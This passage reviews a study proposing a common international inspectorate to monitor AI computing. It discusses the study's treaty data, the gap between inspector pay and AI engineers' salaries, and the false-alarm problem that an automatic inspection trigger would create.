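In bilateral treaties, 95% of the mechanisms relied on the parties inspecting each other. Each party has only one other to inspect. If 100 countries all inspected one another, there would be 9,900 pairings of inspector and inspected, so a common inspectorate saves a great deal of work. Andersson Sundén and colleagues also think the inspectorate's findings are harder to dismiss as political.

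Institutional inspectors used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as inspectors from the parties. An institution can spread the cost of cameras, seals and sensors over many countries and years. The three researchers therefore propose monitoring AI computing continuously and visiting when something looks wrong. An agency doing this would struggle to hire, because nuclear and chemical inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at AI developers may earn $500,000 to $3 million. In the example of the three evaluators, low pay could push the neutral institute's detection rate well below 60%.

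The sample is small. The published percentages would fit 3 of 61 bilateral mechanisms and 18 of 38 multilateral ones, so reclassifying a few could noticeably change the tenfold gap. The sample also includes only treaties that governments concluded, and if Coe and Vaynman are right, the hardest cases never became treaties. The database therefore shows which inspectors governments have accepted, but not which ones catch the most cheating.

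Andersson Sundén and colleagues also claim that governments do not request challenge inspections when the suspected violator has a great power as its patron. This is plausible, since a small country that accused an American or Chinese ally could lose trade or military protection. But they make the claim in their recommendations and give no figures for it, and the work came out of a two-day research event in April 2026. Governments also made no challenge requests under the chemical weapons treaty in its first 25 years, even against countries without a powerful patron, so there must be other reasons for their reluctance.

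Their remedy is to let unusual computing activity trigger an inspection automatically, so that no government has to make an accusation. False alarms would be a practical problem. If an agency monitored 500 data centres and each had a 1% chance of a false alarm in any month, it would have to investigate about five innocent sites a month. With an automatic trigger, Uruguay would not have to accuse the United States, but American officials would still decide whether to let the inspectors in.
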